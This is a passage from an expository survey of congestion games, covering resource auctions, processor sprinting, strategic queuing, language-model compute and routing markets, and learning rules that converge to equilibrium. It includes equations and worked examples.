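2. At the current prices, a program picks the team's cheapest bundle, or nothing if even that costs too much.
3. The price rises slightly for every resource that teams want more of than is available, and step 2 repeats.
4. The auction ends when no resource is short, and everyone pays the same price per unit.

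With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. It always ends if each team only buys or only sells, but it can run forever in some contrived cases where teams do both. The final prices prevent shortages but may not produce the most valuable allocation. The operator sets the starting prices by choosing the curve $\phi$, without calculating the delay that each team causes, so they are not marginal-cost tolls.

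Google ran six of these auctions over several months. Most purchases were in underused clusters and most sales were in overused ones. Some large teams sold their capacity in expensive clusters and moved, while others paid large premiums to keep growing there. Stokely and colleagues attribute the difference to the engineering work needed to move, which teams know better than planners do. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.09%, so teams apparently learned to predict prices. The paper also reports better overall use of the clusters, but gives no figure.

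### Processors that share a power supply

A processor can "sprint" by briefly switching on extra cores and running them faster. In *The Computational Sprinting Game*, Fan, Zahedi and Lee (2016) found that sprinting made data-analysis programs run two to seven times as fast and used 1.8 times the power. They estimated that a chip can sprint for about 150 seconds and then needs about 300 seconds to cool.

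Chips in the same rack share a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker never trips if fewer than a quarter of the chips sprint together and always trips if more than three quarters do. Between these limits, the probability of a trip rises linearly with the number of chips sprinting. When the breaker trips, batteries keep the chips running, but no chip may sprint again until the batteries recharge, which takes eight to ten times as long as a sprint.

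The load is the number of sprinting chips, but the cost of overload falls on every chip in the rack, and it comes later. Each chip therefore has to weigh a sprint now against a more useful one later. Let $V_A$, $V_C$ and $V_R$ be the expected value of future work for a chip that is ready to sprint, cooling or waiting for batteries. Let $P$ be the probability that the breaker trips, and $\delta$ a discount factor slightly below 1. If sprinting now gains $u$, the two options are worth

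$$\text{sprint: } u + \delta\,[(1-P)V_C + P V_R] \qquad \text{wait: } \delta\,[(1-P)V_A + P V_R]$$

The chip should therefore sprint when

$$u > \delta\,(1-P)\,(V_A - V_C)$$

The term for waiting on batteries cancels because one chip among a thousand barely changes $P$. This is the congestion effect again, since each chip's decision leaves out the small risk it adds for the others. Under the formula, a higher risk of tripping also makes chips sprint more readily, because a chip that waits may lose its chance anyway.

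A coordinating program finds the equilibrium by starting with a guess for $P$, calculating the best thresholds, working out how many chips would sprint, and updating $P$. It repeats these steps until $P$ stops changing. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 chips using recorded runs of 11 programs. With equilibrium thresholds, the chips completed up to 6.8 times as many tasks as chips that sprinted whenever they could. For most programs, they completed about 90% as many tasks as they would have under the best centrally enforced threshold.

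Two programs reached only 36% and 65% of that level. Their tasks benefit about equally from every sprint, so a chip gains nothing by waiting for a better moment. According to the model's formulas, if every chip sprints whenever it can, about a third of them sprint in any round outside recovery. The breaker then has a one-in-six chance of tripping in each such round, and the chips spend more than half their time waiting for batteries to recharge. The breaker would not trip if at most a quarter of the chips sprinted at once.

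Equilibrium also performs worse when recovery takes longer. If tripping the breaker once ended sprinting forever, the chips would do best to stay below the danger level. But each chip could safely sprint more often if all the others sprinted less, so they would all sprint more and eventually trip the breaker. Fan and colleagues suggest a sprinting ban for chips that do not follow their assigned thresholds, which would require the coordinator to monitor them.

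### Jobs that return

In Naor's model, a customer who finds the queue too long leaves for good. An internet router whose packet fails usually sends it again, so crowding today adds to the load tomorrow. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, study routers that compete for servers under these conditions. Each round works as follows:

1. Router $i$ receives a new job with probability $\lambda_i$.
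2. Every router with unfinished jobs sends its oldest one to a server of its choice.
3. Each server attempts the oldest job it receives. Server $j$ succeeds with probability $\mu_j$, and all unfinished jobs go back to their routers.
4. Each router learns only whether its own job succeeded.

An outcome here is good if the expected backlog stays bounded over time. A central controller can essentially achieve this whenever, for every $k$, the $k$ fastest servers can complete more jobs per round than the $k$ busiest routers receive. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that routers with low regret also keep the backlog bounded if this condition still holds when every server's success rate is halved.

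To see why, consider a long run of rounds after which $k$ routers still hold very old jobs, and pair each of these routers with one of the $k$ fastest servers. Let $B$ be the number of old jobs that these servers complete during the run, and let $F$ be the number of times one of them could have completed a job but received no old one. In those $F$ cases, an old job from the paired router would have had priority, so low regret means that the router completed nearly as many jobs with the servers it chose as it would have in those cases. The total number of old jobs completed is therefore at least $B$ and at least nearly $F$, so it is at least nearly half of $B+F$, the total capacity of the $k$ servers. Since half their capacity exceeds the rate at which any $k$ routers receive jobs, the old backlog shrinks.

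Low regret alone cannot guarantee a stable backlog when the servers' capacity is less than twice the arrival rate. Suppose ten routers each receive a job in 10.1% of rounds. One server always succeeds, and nine others each succeed 9.9% of the time. If all the routers use the first server, each completes a job in 10% of rounds, which is better than it could do with any other server. But 1.01 jobs arrive per round and only one is completed, so the backlog grows forever, although the ten servers could together complete almost 1.9 jobs per round. With more routers, the ratio of capacity to arrivals in such examples approaches 2.

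The guarantee also depends on giving old jobs priority. If servers choose at random among the jobs they receive, many lightly used routers can crowd the fast servers and keep a busy router from clearing its backlog. Gaitonde and Tardos showed that this can happen even when capacity exceeds the amount needed under central control by a factor that grows as the cube root of the number of routers.

### What patience gains

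The ten routers have no regret even though their backlogs grow without limit. Regret takes the other routers' play as given, so it ignores how a different choice would have changed later competition. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, therefore consider patient routers. Each one chooses a fixed probability of using each server to minimise the long-run growth of its own backlog.

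In their example, two routers each receive a job in 51% of rounds. One server always succeeds and the other succeeds 49% of the time. If both routers always use the perfect server, an average of 1.02 jobs arrive per round and only one is completed, so the backlog grows. If the first router instead sends 5% of its jobs to the slower server, the servers complete an average of $1 + 0.05 \times 0.49 = 1.0245$ jobs per round while both routers have a backlog, which is enough to stop the growth. The first router's jobs do slightly worse at the slower server, but the second router clears its old jobs faster, so the first has priority more often when it returns to the perfect server.

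Gaitonde and Tardos proved that, with patient routers, every equilibrium keeps the backlog bounded if capacity is $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, times what central control needs. This number comes from the case where $n$ identical routers choose at random among $n$ identical servers. The probability that a server receives no job is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$, or 37%, as $n$ grows. Only 63% of the capacity is then used, and $1/0.63$ is about 1.58. The theorem does not provide a learning rule that reaches such an equilibrium, but standard learning rules can achieve the low regret that the factor of 2 requires.

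*Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for priority by letting each server hold one job until the job succeeds. A server with room accepts one of the arriving jobs at random. Holding jobs also lets a router use several slow servers at once. For example, a router might receive a job in half of all rounds, while each server succeeds a third of the time. If failed jobs return to the router immediately, no number of servers is enough, because the router can try only one server per round. If each server can hold a job, two servers are enough when the router alternates between them.

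Abel and colleagues proved that low regret keeps the backlog bounded if total capacity is more than three times the total arrival rate and every router receives jobs in fewer than half of all rounds. If every server has a job at least half the time, the servers complete jobs at about half their total capacity or more, which exceeds the arrival rate. Otherwise, some server has room more than half the time, and a router with a lasting backlog could have had about half its attempts accepted there. Low regret means the router does nearly that well, so it sends jobs to servers faster than new ones arrive. The authors also showed that low regret cannot guarantee a bounded backlog if the required ratio of capacity to arrivals is lowered below 2, but they do not know whether 3 can be reduced.

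*Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) considers users who can hold jobs back before sending them to a central server. According to Abel and colleagues, both equilibrium play and low regret keep the system stable if the penalties for unfinished jobs are large enough.

### Fine-tuning or prompting

A user can adapt a language model to a task by including worked examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to fit the examples. Fine-tuning takes more computation per example. In Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, a continuum of users choose between these methods while sharing a platform's processors. A user who chooses method $a$ and $N$ examples has a cost of

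$$E_a(N) + R_a N\,[\,p + h(R)\,]$$

where $E_a(N)$ is the error that remains, $R_a$ is the computation needed per example and $p$ is its price per unit. The last term, $h(R)$, is the cost of waiting per unit of computation when total demand is $R$. The load is total computation, so a user who fine-tunes on a thousand examples adds far more to it than one who prompts with ten.

An equilibrium exists, and its congestion level $R$ is unique. If users expect a higher $R$, each unit of computation costs them more, so they demand the same amount or less. Total demand therefore cannot rise as expected demand rises, and the two can be equal at only one level. Different combinations of individual choices may produce that level.

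To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues use simplified error formulas. Suppose a task has $d$ dimensions, of which the model's original training covers $r$. Then

$$E_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{2\sigma^2 r}{N + s} + (d-r)\,\tau, \qquad E_{\text{fine-tune}} = \frac{2\sigma^2 d}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the examples, $\tau$ measures how much tasks vary in each dimension, and $s$ is a constant. Extra examples in a prompt cannot reduce the second term, because prompting can only draw on what the model already covers. Fine-tuning can remove all the error but needs more computation. Users therefore favour fine-tuning when computation is cheap and prompting when the platform is crowded.

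This can have surprising effects. If each unit of computation costs $H$ in money and waiting, a user who fine-tunes does best by using

$$R_{\text{fine-tune}}\,N = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 d\,R_{\text{fine-tune}}}{H}}$$

units. If fine-tuning starts to need four times as much computation per example and $H$ stays the same, she uses half as many examples but twice as much computation. When prompting is cheap enough, congestion therefore rises at first as fine-tuning becomes more demanding, then falls as users switch to prompting. Noisier examples can have a similar effect, because users first compensate with more data and then give up. More precise original training always reduces congestion, but covering more of the task can increase it.

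Zhang and colleagues tested the error formulas by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on linear regression tasks. As predicted, the better method depended on the number of examples. They also reviewed 21 AI platforms and found that the share offering both methods rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025. This fits their proof that offering both never lowers a platform's maximum profit, although platforms may have had other reasons for doing so. Neither the experiment nor the review measured how users respond to crowding.

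### Choosing among providers

Routing platforms such as OpenRouter let an application divide its requests among language models from many providers. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, treat each application as a player with a fixed number of tokens, or pieces of text, to process. If application $i$ sends $f_{ij}$ tokens to provider $j$, its total cost is

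$$C_i = \sum_j f_{ij}\Big(w_p\,p_j + w_q\,\frac{F_j}{\alpha_j} + w_d\,d_{ij} - b_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the provider's price, $F_j$ is its total traffic, $\alpha_j$ is its capacity and $d_{ij}$ is the time to the first token of a reply. The term $b_j$ is the value users place on the model's quality and brand, and the $w$'s are weights.

The game has the potential function

$$\Phi = \sum_{i,j}(w_p p_j + w_d d_{ij} - b_j)\,f_{ij} + \sum_j \frac{w_q}{2\alpha_j}\Big(F_j^2 + \sum_i f_{ij}^2\Big)$$

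which has the same form as the potential for players of different sizes with affine costs. Applications can also split their traffic, and $\Phi$ then has a single minimum, so the equilibrium is unique.

Because each application is large, it considers how the crowding it causes slows its own requests, but not those of others. Suppose two applications each have 10 million tokens to send. Provider A is cheaper than provider B by 1 per million tokens, and crowding adds a cost of $F/10$ per million tokens when a provider handles $F$ million in total. At equilibrium, each application sends 67% of its tokens to A. Many tiny users with the same total traffic would send 75% to A. Total cost is lowest when 62.5% of the tokens go to A.

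Guo and colleagues also calculate the price that maximises one provider's revenue when its rivals' prices stay fixed and applications respond. Their method speeds up the search by merging less important rivals. In four simulated markets with 4 to 13 models, it took one to five seconds and found prices that earned 95% to 98.5% of the maximum revenue.

The simulations use three months of OpenRouter data for 20 popular models and 20 applications. In a market for coding assistance with 13 models and eight applications, the fitted game accounted for about 90% of the variation in traffic. Guo and colleagues report that including crowding improves the fit, but they had no direct measure of capacity, so they set $\alpha_j$ to a model's traffic divided by its official speed in tokens per second. The crowding term $F_j/\alpha_j$ at the observed traffic then equals the official speed, so faster models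 count as more crowded. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that applications avoid crowded providers.

### When the number of users is a poor measure

Gaspard and Leonard (2026) prove in *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* that when two queues have the same rising cost function, people are in equilibrium exactly when the queue lengths differ by at most one. In their model, people follow preferences that depend partly on what others favour. People reach equilibrium in finite expected time under certain conditions, including a strong enough reaction to the difference in length. Gaspard and Leonard assume that nobody arrives or leaves and that everyone adds the same amount to a queue.

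Jobs in a data centre vary much more. A server with five one-second jobs will be free sooner than one with a single one-minute job, although its queue is longer. Zhang and colleagues account for this by measuring load as total work, but Rosenthal's general guarantee of a pure equilibrium with finitely many players then no longer applies. Total work can also be a poor measure when jobs need different resources. A server may have idle processors but no free memory, so Google's market priced processors and memory separately.

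Batching changes the shape of the cost function. A processor that generates text must read the model's parameters from memory at each step, but one read can serve many requests. Suppose a read takes 20 milliseconds and each request adds 0.2 milliseconds. A step then takes 20.2 milliseconds for one request and 30 for fifty. Each user waits about 50% longer, but the processor produces about 34 times as much text per second. Rosenthal's theorem still applies if all requests are alike. Much longer texts take more memory and processing, so when some requests have them, the number of requests alone no longer determines the delay.

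Priorities are another reason that delay may not depend only on the number of users. If paid requests always go ahead of free ones, ten free requests add nothing to a paid request's delay, but the paid request delays all ten. A user's delay then depends on who else is present. Priorities can be useful, since Gaitonde and Tardos's guarantees depend on letting older jobs go first.

In many cloud services, a scheduling program assigns users' jobs to servers. The loads on individual machines then reflect the scheduler's rules and need not be an equilibrium of users' choices. Users may still choose a provider, a method or the amount of work to send, and a congestion game can describe those decisions if its cost function reflects how the whole service performs under its scheduler. In Google's market, for example, teams bought long-term quotas, and a separate scheduler assigned their jobs to machines.

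## Learning from one's own costs alone, 2022 to 2026

The multiplicative-weights rule requires the cost of every option, including those not chosen. A commuter learns only how long her own road took that morning, so she sometimes has to take a road that looks worse to check whether it still is. What she learns goes out of date because the other drivers are learning too. She may also have more routes than she could ever try. Since 2022, researchers have designed learning rules for these conditions and proved how fast the rules approach equilibrium.

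The problem is easier with semi-bandit feedback, which the server user has, than with bandit feedback. An advertiser with bandit feedback sees only total sales and must also work out which websites produced them.

### Nash regret

Most of this research measures progress by Nash regret. Let $\pi^t$ be the mixed strategies that the players use in round $t$, and let $C_i$ be player $i$'s expected cost. The Nash regret after $T$ rounds is

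$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \Big[\, C_i(\pi^t) - \min_{s} C_i(s, \pi^t_{-i}) \Big]$$

The bracket is the amount player $i$ could have saved in that round by switching alone to her best strategy $s$. The largest such saving is zero exactly when the round's strategies are an equilibrium.

Ordinary regret can be zero when Nash regret is not. Suppose two users choose between two servers, where each user's cost is the number of users $n$ on their server, and repeat a four-round cycle. User 1 plays A, A, B, B while user 2 plays A, B, B, A. Each has costs of 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. Staying on either server throughout would also have given an average of 1.5, so neither has ordinary regret. But whenever they share a server, either could lower their own cost by 1 by moving alone, so Nash regret grows by 1 every second round.

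If Nash regret grows more slowly than $T$, the largest possible saving per round tends to zero on average. For example, if this saving averages 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, it can exceed 0.1 in at most 1,000 of them. A round picked at random is therefore probably close to equilibrium. However, the players may not know which rounds are close, and the latest one could be far from equilibrium.

### A controller that directs everyone

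Cui and colleagues first consider a controller, such as a navigation app, that chooses for all the players and sees all their results. The app has a reason to assign equilibrium routes even if other routes would lower the total delay, because at equilibrium no driver can gain by ignoring the app.

Their algorithm uses optimism to decide what to explore. In terms of costs, it works as follows:

1. For each resource and each possible load, average the costs observed so far.
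2. Subtract a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ observations, so that loads the controller has rarely seen look cheap.
3. Find an equilibrium of the game with these estimated costs, and have everyone play it.
4. Record the new costs and return to step 1.

With $m$ players and $F$ resources, the controller has only $mF$ costs to learn. For 100 drivers on twenty pairs of parallel roads, that is 4,000 costs, although each driver has over a million routes. With costs between 0 and 1, four users, 10,000 rounds and an accepted 5% chance of error, the bonus for a given load still takes about 3,000 observations to fall to 0.1.

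In step 3, the estimated costs also depend only on load, so the estimated game is itself a congestion game. The controller can therefore find an approximate equilibrium quickly by moving one player at a time and ignoring very small gains.

The bonuses also limit how far the players can be from a true equilibrium. With high probability, no estimated cost is above the true one, so a player who deviates incurs at least the estimated cost of her new strategy. Under the estimated costs, deviating gains her almost nothing. She can gain more than that only if her current strategy costs more than estimated, and that error is at most twice the bonuses on the resources she uses.

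It remains to add up the bonuses. For one resource at one load, they total about $2\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ observations, leaving out a slowly growing factor. The total over all loads is highest when the $T$ rounds are spread evenly over the $m$ possible loads, which gives $2\sqrt{mT}$. Over all $F$ resources, Nash regret therefore grows at most in proportion to

$$F\sqrt{mT}$$

apart from logarithmic factors.

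When players report only totals, the controller has to work out how much each resource contributed. Suppose an advertiser sells 500 units through sites 1 and 2, 400 through sites 2 and 3, and 300 through sites 1 and 3, with the same loads each time. Then sites 1, 2 and 3 must have contributed 200, 300 and 100. Cui and colleagues estimate the contributions from noisy totals with a form of linear regression, and the bound rises to $mF^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$.

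### Estimating costs without a controller

A player on her own sees only the resources she used, but she knows how likely she was to use them. Importance weighting uses these probabilities to correct for the missing observations. If she uses resource $r$ with probability $x_r$ and it costs $c_r$, her estimate for that round is

$$\hat c_r = \begin{cases} c_r / x_r & \text{if she used it} \\ 0 & \text{if she did not} \end{cases}$$

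Suppose a player chooses a server with probability 0.25 and its cost is 3. She records $3 / 0.25 = 12$ when she uses it and 0 when she does not. The estimate is wrong in every single round, but on average it is $0.25 \times 12 = 3$, the true cost.

The estimate is noisy for resources she rarely chooses. At a probability of 0.25 its standard deviation is about 5. At a probability of 0.01 she records 300 about once in a hundred rounds, and the standard deviation is about 30. She therefore has to keep using every resource fairly often, even those that seem bad, and this exploration adds to her total cost.

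In the decentralised algorithm of Cui and colleagues, each player keeps the same mixed strategy for a long block of rounds and estimates what each of her strategies would cost. She then shifts some probability towards the strategy with the lowest estimated cost. This update is a step of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique for minimising a function. When a player switches strategy, her cost and the potential change by the same amount, so the players together reduce the expected potential without computing it.

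Each player also reserves a small share of her rounds for exploration. With semi-bandit feedback, she only needs to explore a short list of strategies that together include every resource she can use. With bandit feedback, she chooses how often to explore each strategy so as to minimize the largest estimation error across all her strategies.

The long blocks make learning slow. Cui and colleagues use $K$ blocks of $K^2$ rounds each, so $T = K^3$. The sum of the possible savings, counted once per block, grows as $\sqrt{K}$. Multiplying by the $K^2$ rounds in each block gives Nash regret that grows as $K^{5/2}$, or $T^{5/6}$. The average possible saving per round then falls as $T^{-1/6}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ under the controller. Making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many under the controller.

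The decentralised algorithm has two other weaknesses. It updates a separate probability for every strategy, which is impractical for a driver with a million routes. It also does not guarantee low ordinary regret, so a player may do badly if the others use different rules. Cui and colleagues left open whether one rule could both guarantee low regret and converge to equilibrium.

### Gradient descent on probabilities

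Panageas and colleagues found such a rule for semi-bandit feedback. Each player keeps track of one probability per resource instead of one per strategy. On the twenty pairs of roads, that means 40 numbers instead of over a million. In each round she does the following:

1. Find a small set of strategies, with probabilities, that together use each resource with the required probability. One more strategy than there are resources is always enough.
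2. Pick one of these strategies at random and observe the cost of each resource in it.
3. Compute the importance-weighted estimates, and subtract a small multiple of each from that resource's probability.
4. Move to the nearest set of probabilities that matches some mix of her strategies and keeps every usable resource above a minimum probability.

Suppose she has two servers, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and the multiple is 0.01. If she uses the first server at a cost of 3, her estimate of 12 lowers its probability by 0.12, to 0.13. The two probabilities then add up to 0.88, so step 4 adds 0.06 to each, giving 0.19 and 0.81.

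The derivative of the expected potential with respect to a player's probability of using a resource is the expected cost she would incur by using it. When everyone follows the rule, the players therefore perform noisy gradient descent on the potential. Panageas and colleagues proved that the average saving from deviating over $T$ rounds falls as $T^{-1/5}$. A player who follows the rule also has ordinary regret of at most order $T^{4/5}$, whatever the others do.

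The minimum probability helps to explain the slow rate because it falls only as $t^{-1/5}$. After 100,000 rounds, a user with two servers still chooses each at least 10% of the time. If one server always costs 2 more than the other, exploration still adds 0.2 to her average cost per round. Other settings reduce the growth of ordinary regret to $T^{3/4}$, but the proven rate of convergence to equilibrium then slows to $T^{-1/8}$.

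The bounds also grow as large powers of the numbers of players and resources. With ten of each, a tolerance of 0.1 and constant factors left out, the bound of Panageas and colleagues is about $3 \times 10^{18}$ rounds, and the corresponding bound of Cui and colleagues is $10^{27}$. These numbers are impractically large, but they are worst-case limits, not predictions. In simulations on a chain of paired roads with hundreds of thousands of routes, Panageas and colleagues found that the possible saving fell roughly as $t^{-1/2}$ and was also small for the final strategies. The simulations used 2, 5 and 20 players on one type of network, so they do not show how the rule behaves in a city.

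Players can also run exponential weights while storing only one number per resource. In *Taming the Exponential Action Set*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) study players who each choose $k$ of $F$ resources and weight each set by the product of its resources' weights. A player choosing 3 of 40 resources has 9,880 possible sets but needs only 40 weights. Her ordinary regret is at most on the order of $kF\sqrt{T}$, which grows more slowly with $T$ than $T^{4/5}$. If play comes close to a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by deviating, it converges almost exponentially fast. The theorem does not guarantee that play gets that close from an arbitrary start.

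### Learning from totals

*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* showed that low regret and convergence can also be achieved together when players see only their own total cost. Its learning rule uses the fact that a player can often infer the cost of a route she has not taken from the total costs of routes she has taken.

Suppose a driver takes road $a$ or $b$ and then road $c$ or $d$. If $a$ and $c$ take 30 minutes in total, $a$ and $d$ take 35, and $b$ and $c$ take 28, then $b$ and $d$ must take $28 + 35 - 30 = 33$ minutes. With twenty such pairs of roads, the times of 21 well-chosen routes are enough to work out the times of all the others.

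The choice of these 21 routes matters because her estimates contain errors. If each pair has an upper and a lower road, she could try the route with only upper roads and the twenty routes with a single lower road. To estimate the route with only lower roads, she would add the twenty totals and subtract the all-upper total nineteen times. A one-minute error in the all-upper total would then become a nineteen-minute error in the estimate.

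A better list starts with the all-upper route, and each later route switches one more pair to its lower road, working from the beginning of the trip. She can then estimate any route's total by adding and subtracting totals from the list, using each at most once. An error of one minute in one total changes the estimate by at most a minute.

Mathematicians call such a list a barycentric spanner. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* gives a fast way to construct one for any network in which drivers cannot return to a junction they have left. Each player sets aside some rounds for the routes on the list and follows gradient descent in the rest, much as in the semi-bandit rule.

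As before, the average saving from deviating falls as $T^{-1/5}$ and ordinary regret grows as $T^{4/5}$, but the bounds contain higher powers of the numbers of players and resources. Older rules for bandit feedback limit ordinary regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, but nobody has proved that they lead to an equilibrium of a congestion game. In games without a convenient structure such as a road network, each update of the new rule may take exponentially long.

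### Convergence of the strategies in play

These guarantees all hold on average, so the latest round can still be far from equilibrium. The players cannot always fix this by averaging their past strategies. Suppose server A costs each user $n$ and server B costs $1.5n$. With two users, there is one equilibrium in which user 1 takes A and user 2 takes B, and another in which they swap. If they alternate between the two, every round is an equilibrium, but each user's average strategy is to toss a coin. If both do that, the expected cost is 1.5 on A and 2.25 on B, so each would prefer A.

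Michou and colleagues therefore looked for a rule whose current strategies converge, a property called last-iterate convergence. This is difficult because gradient descent reliably finds the minimum of a convex function, but the expected potential of an atomic game is not convex: it curves downwards when players disagree.

Take two users and two identical servers that each cost $n$. The potential is 3 if they share and 2 if they don't, so its expected value is 2 plus the probability that they share. If both choose A with probability $\tfrac12 + d$, they share more often than with fair coins, and the expected potential is

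$$2.5 + 2d^2$$

If one chooses A with probability $\tfrac12 + d$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12 - d$, they share less often, and it is

$$2.5 - 2d^2$$

The coin-toss equilibrium is therefore a minimum as long as the users act alike, but a maximum along the direction in which they separate.

Michou and colleagues repair this by adding a consensus penalty. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s list of probabilities and $\bar x$ is the average over all players, the penalty is

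$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar x \rVert^2$$

In the example, the penalty adds $2\rho d^2$ when the users disagree. The second expression becomes $2.5 + 2(\rho - 1)d^2$, which curves upwards if $\rho$ is greater than 1. The penalty is zero when all players use the same probabilities, so the symmetric equilibrium stays where it was and becomes the only minimum.

For a single player, the penalty raises the cost of resources she uses more than the average player does and lowers the cost of those she uses less. She cannot see the others' probabilities, but she can estimate their average from the loads on the resources she uses. If she uses a server with probability 0.25 and finds two other users there, she divides two by 0.25 and records eight. When she doesn't use the server, she records zero. By the same argument as for costs, the estimate is correct on average.

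If everyone follows this rule, the largest expected gain from deviating falls at least as fast as

$$t^{-1/3}$$

in every round $t$ and from any starting point. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds, compared with 100,000 times under the rule of Panageas and colleagues. The rate again reflects a compromise over exploration, whose share of play also falls as $t^{-1/3}$. Less exploration would bring the players' choices closer to equilibrium but make their estimates noisier.

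The result requires that all players have the same options, as when drivers share an origin and a destination, and that each extra user strictly raises a resource's cost. Players must know how many players there are and either see the load on every resource they use or infer it from the cost. They must also choose a large enough $\rho$. When costs rise linearly with load, $\rho$ only has to exceed the steepest slope. But if an extra user adds between 1 and 3 to the cost depending on the load, $\rho$ must exceed 101 for 100 players. Large penalties also make the estimates noisier.

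The equilibrium the players reach may also be wasteful. With the consensus penalty, the two users each learn to pick a server by coin toss, whereas multiplicative weights usually leads them to different servers at a lower total cost. The penalty's advantages are a proven convergence rate and equal expected costs for everyone.

Research on two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, suggests that the strategies in play inherently converge more slowly (last-iterate convergence) than their averages do. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that the best possible rate under bandit feedback is $t^{-1/2}$ for average strategies, but $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation and $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability for the strategies in play. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues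 (2026) reached $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability when players choose from a continuous range of actions. These limits do not carry over directly to congestion games, where nobody has yet established the best possible rate.

### When the others do not cooperate

The consensus penalty can hurt a player whose opponent does not follow the rule. Suppose user 2 always takes server A. User 1 would then do best by always taking B, at a cost of 1. Michou and colleagues show that with $\rho = 2$ she learns to take A half the time, because the penalty draws her towards user 2's behaviour. Her average cost is then 1.5, and her regret stays at 0.5 per round. They suggest that a player monitor her regret and permanently drop the penalty if that regret grows too large. If everyone follows the original rule, ordinary regret grows only as $T^{2/3}$.

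A player who expects no cooperation can aim for the best result she can guarantee. Wijewardena and Neely (2024), in *Multi-Player Resource-Sharing Games with Fair Reward Allocation*, study this goal when each resource's reward is split equally among its users. Suppose two advertisers each choose one of two sites, and the sites have 300 and 200 visitors to share. An advertiser who always picks the larger site is guaranteed only 150 visitors. Her best guarantee comes from picking the larger site 40% of the time and the smaller site 60% of the time, which gives her 180 visitors on average whichever site her rival chooses.

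When the player does not know the average rewards, Wijewardena and Neely's rule estimates them from the resources she uses. It keeps a worst-case form of regret to the order of $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The rule needs nothing from the other players, but it does not lead the group to an equilibrium, and a player who assumes the worst may miss gains available against ordinary rivals.

### Resources that change with use

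In the games described so far, costs depend only on the current load. Cui and colleagues also study Markov congestion games, in which each resource has a changing state, like the accident-prone road described earlier. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the load, so players have to consider how their choices affect the future state of the roads.

Twenty roads with two states each have over a million joint states. Cui and colleagues assume that, given the loads, each road's state changes independently of the others. Their controller can then learn each road's behaviour separately, and its Nash regret still grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ but depends on the total number of individual road states, here 40, instead of the number of joint states.

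Removing the controller is harder, because these games generally have no exact potential. Rosenthal's argument covers the costs in one round, but a driver who switches also changes the probabilities of later states, which can affect her and other drivers differently. *Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2023) shows that an approximate potential exists if a small change in load changes the probability of each next state only slightly. The guaranteed error $\alpha$ grows with the number of states.

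Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, designed a decentralised rule for games with changing states and an exact potential. Players blend each new cost estimate with earlier ones instead of repeating one strategy for a long block. This lowers the bound on Nash regret from order $T^{5/6}$ to $T^{4/5}$, but the bound rises with the number of joint states. They tested the rule in a simulated Markov congestion game.

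In September 2026, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* proved that when resources change independently, $\alpha$ is small and does not depend on the number of joint states. Players can therefore learn without a controller, and with probability as close to one as desired, Nash regret grows more slowly than $T$.

### Comparing the guarantees

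The table covers games whose resources do not change with use. A best-round guarantee means that at least one round is near equilibrium, though players may not know which. An average guarantee limits the gain from deviating, averaged over all rounds, and so implies a best-round guarantee. A last-iterate guarantee applies to the strategies used in each round, including the latest. The first row gives Michou and colleagues' summary of a result for mirror descent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. The rates leave out logarithmic factors and the effects of the numbers of players, resources and strategies.

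| Method | Feedback | Coordination needed | Guarantee | Largest gain from deviating after $T$ rounds | Increase in rounds for a tenfold smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | Full | Everyone uses the rule | Best round | $T^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| Cui and colleagues, with a controller | Semi-bandit or bandit | A controller sees all results and chooses for everyone | Average | $T^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
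| Cui and colleagues, without a controller | Semi-bandit or bandit | Everyone uses the rule | Average | $T^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 times |
| Panageas and colleagues | Semi-bandit | Everyone uses the rule | Average | $T^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times |
| *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* | Bandit | Everyone uses the rule | Average | $T^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times |
| Michou and colleagues | Semi-bandit, with loads | Everyone uses the rule and has the same options | Last iterate, in expectation | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |

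## What people and AI agents do in these games

The guarantees for learning rules can require an extremely large number of rounds, and most hold only if everyone follows the same rule. People in laboratory experiments follow no prescribed rule, but groups still come close to equilibrium within an hour or two, at least on average. Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models in these games. Some groups of models reached equilibrium almost immediately, while others stayed in a traffic jam for 100 rounds even though any one of the models could have left it.

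### Eighteen drivers and two roads

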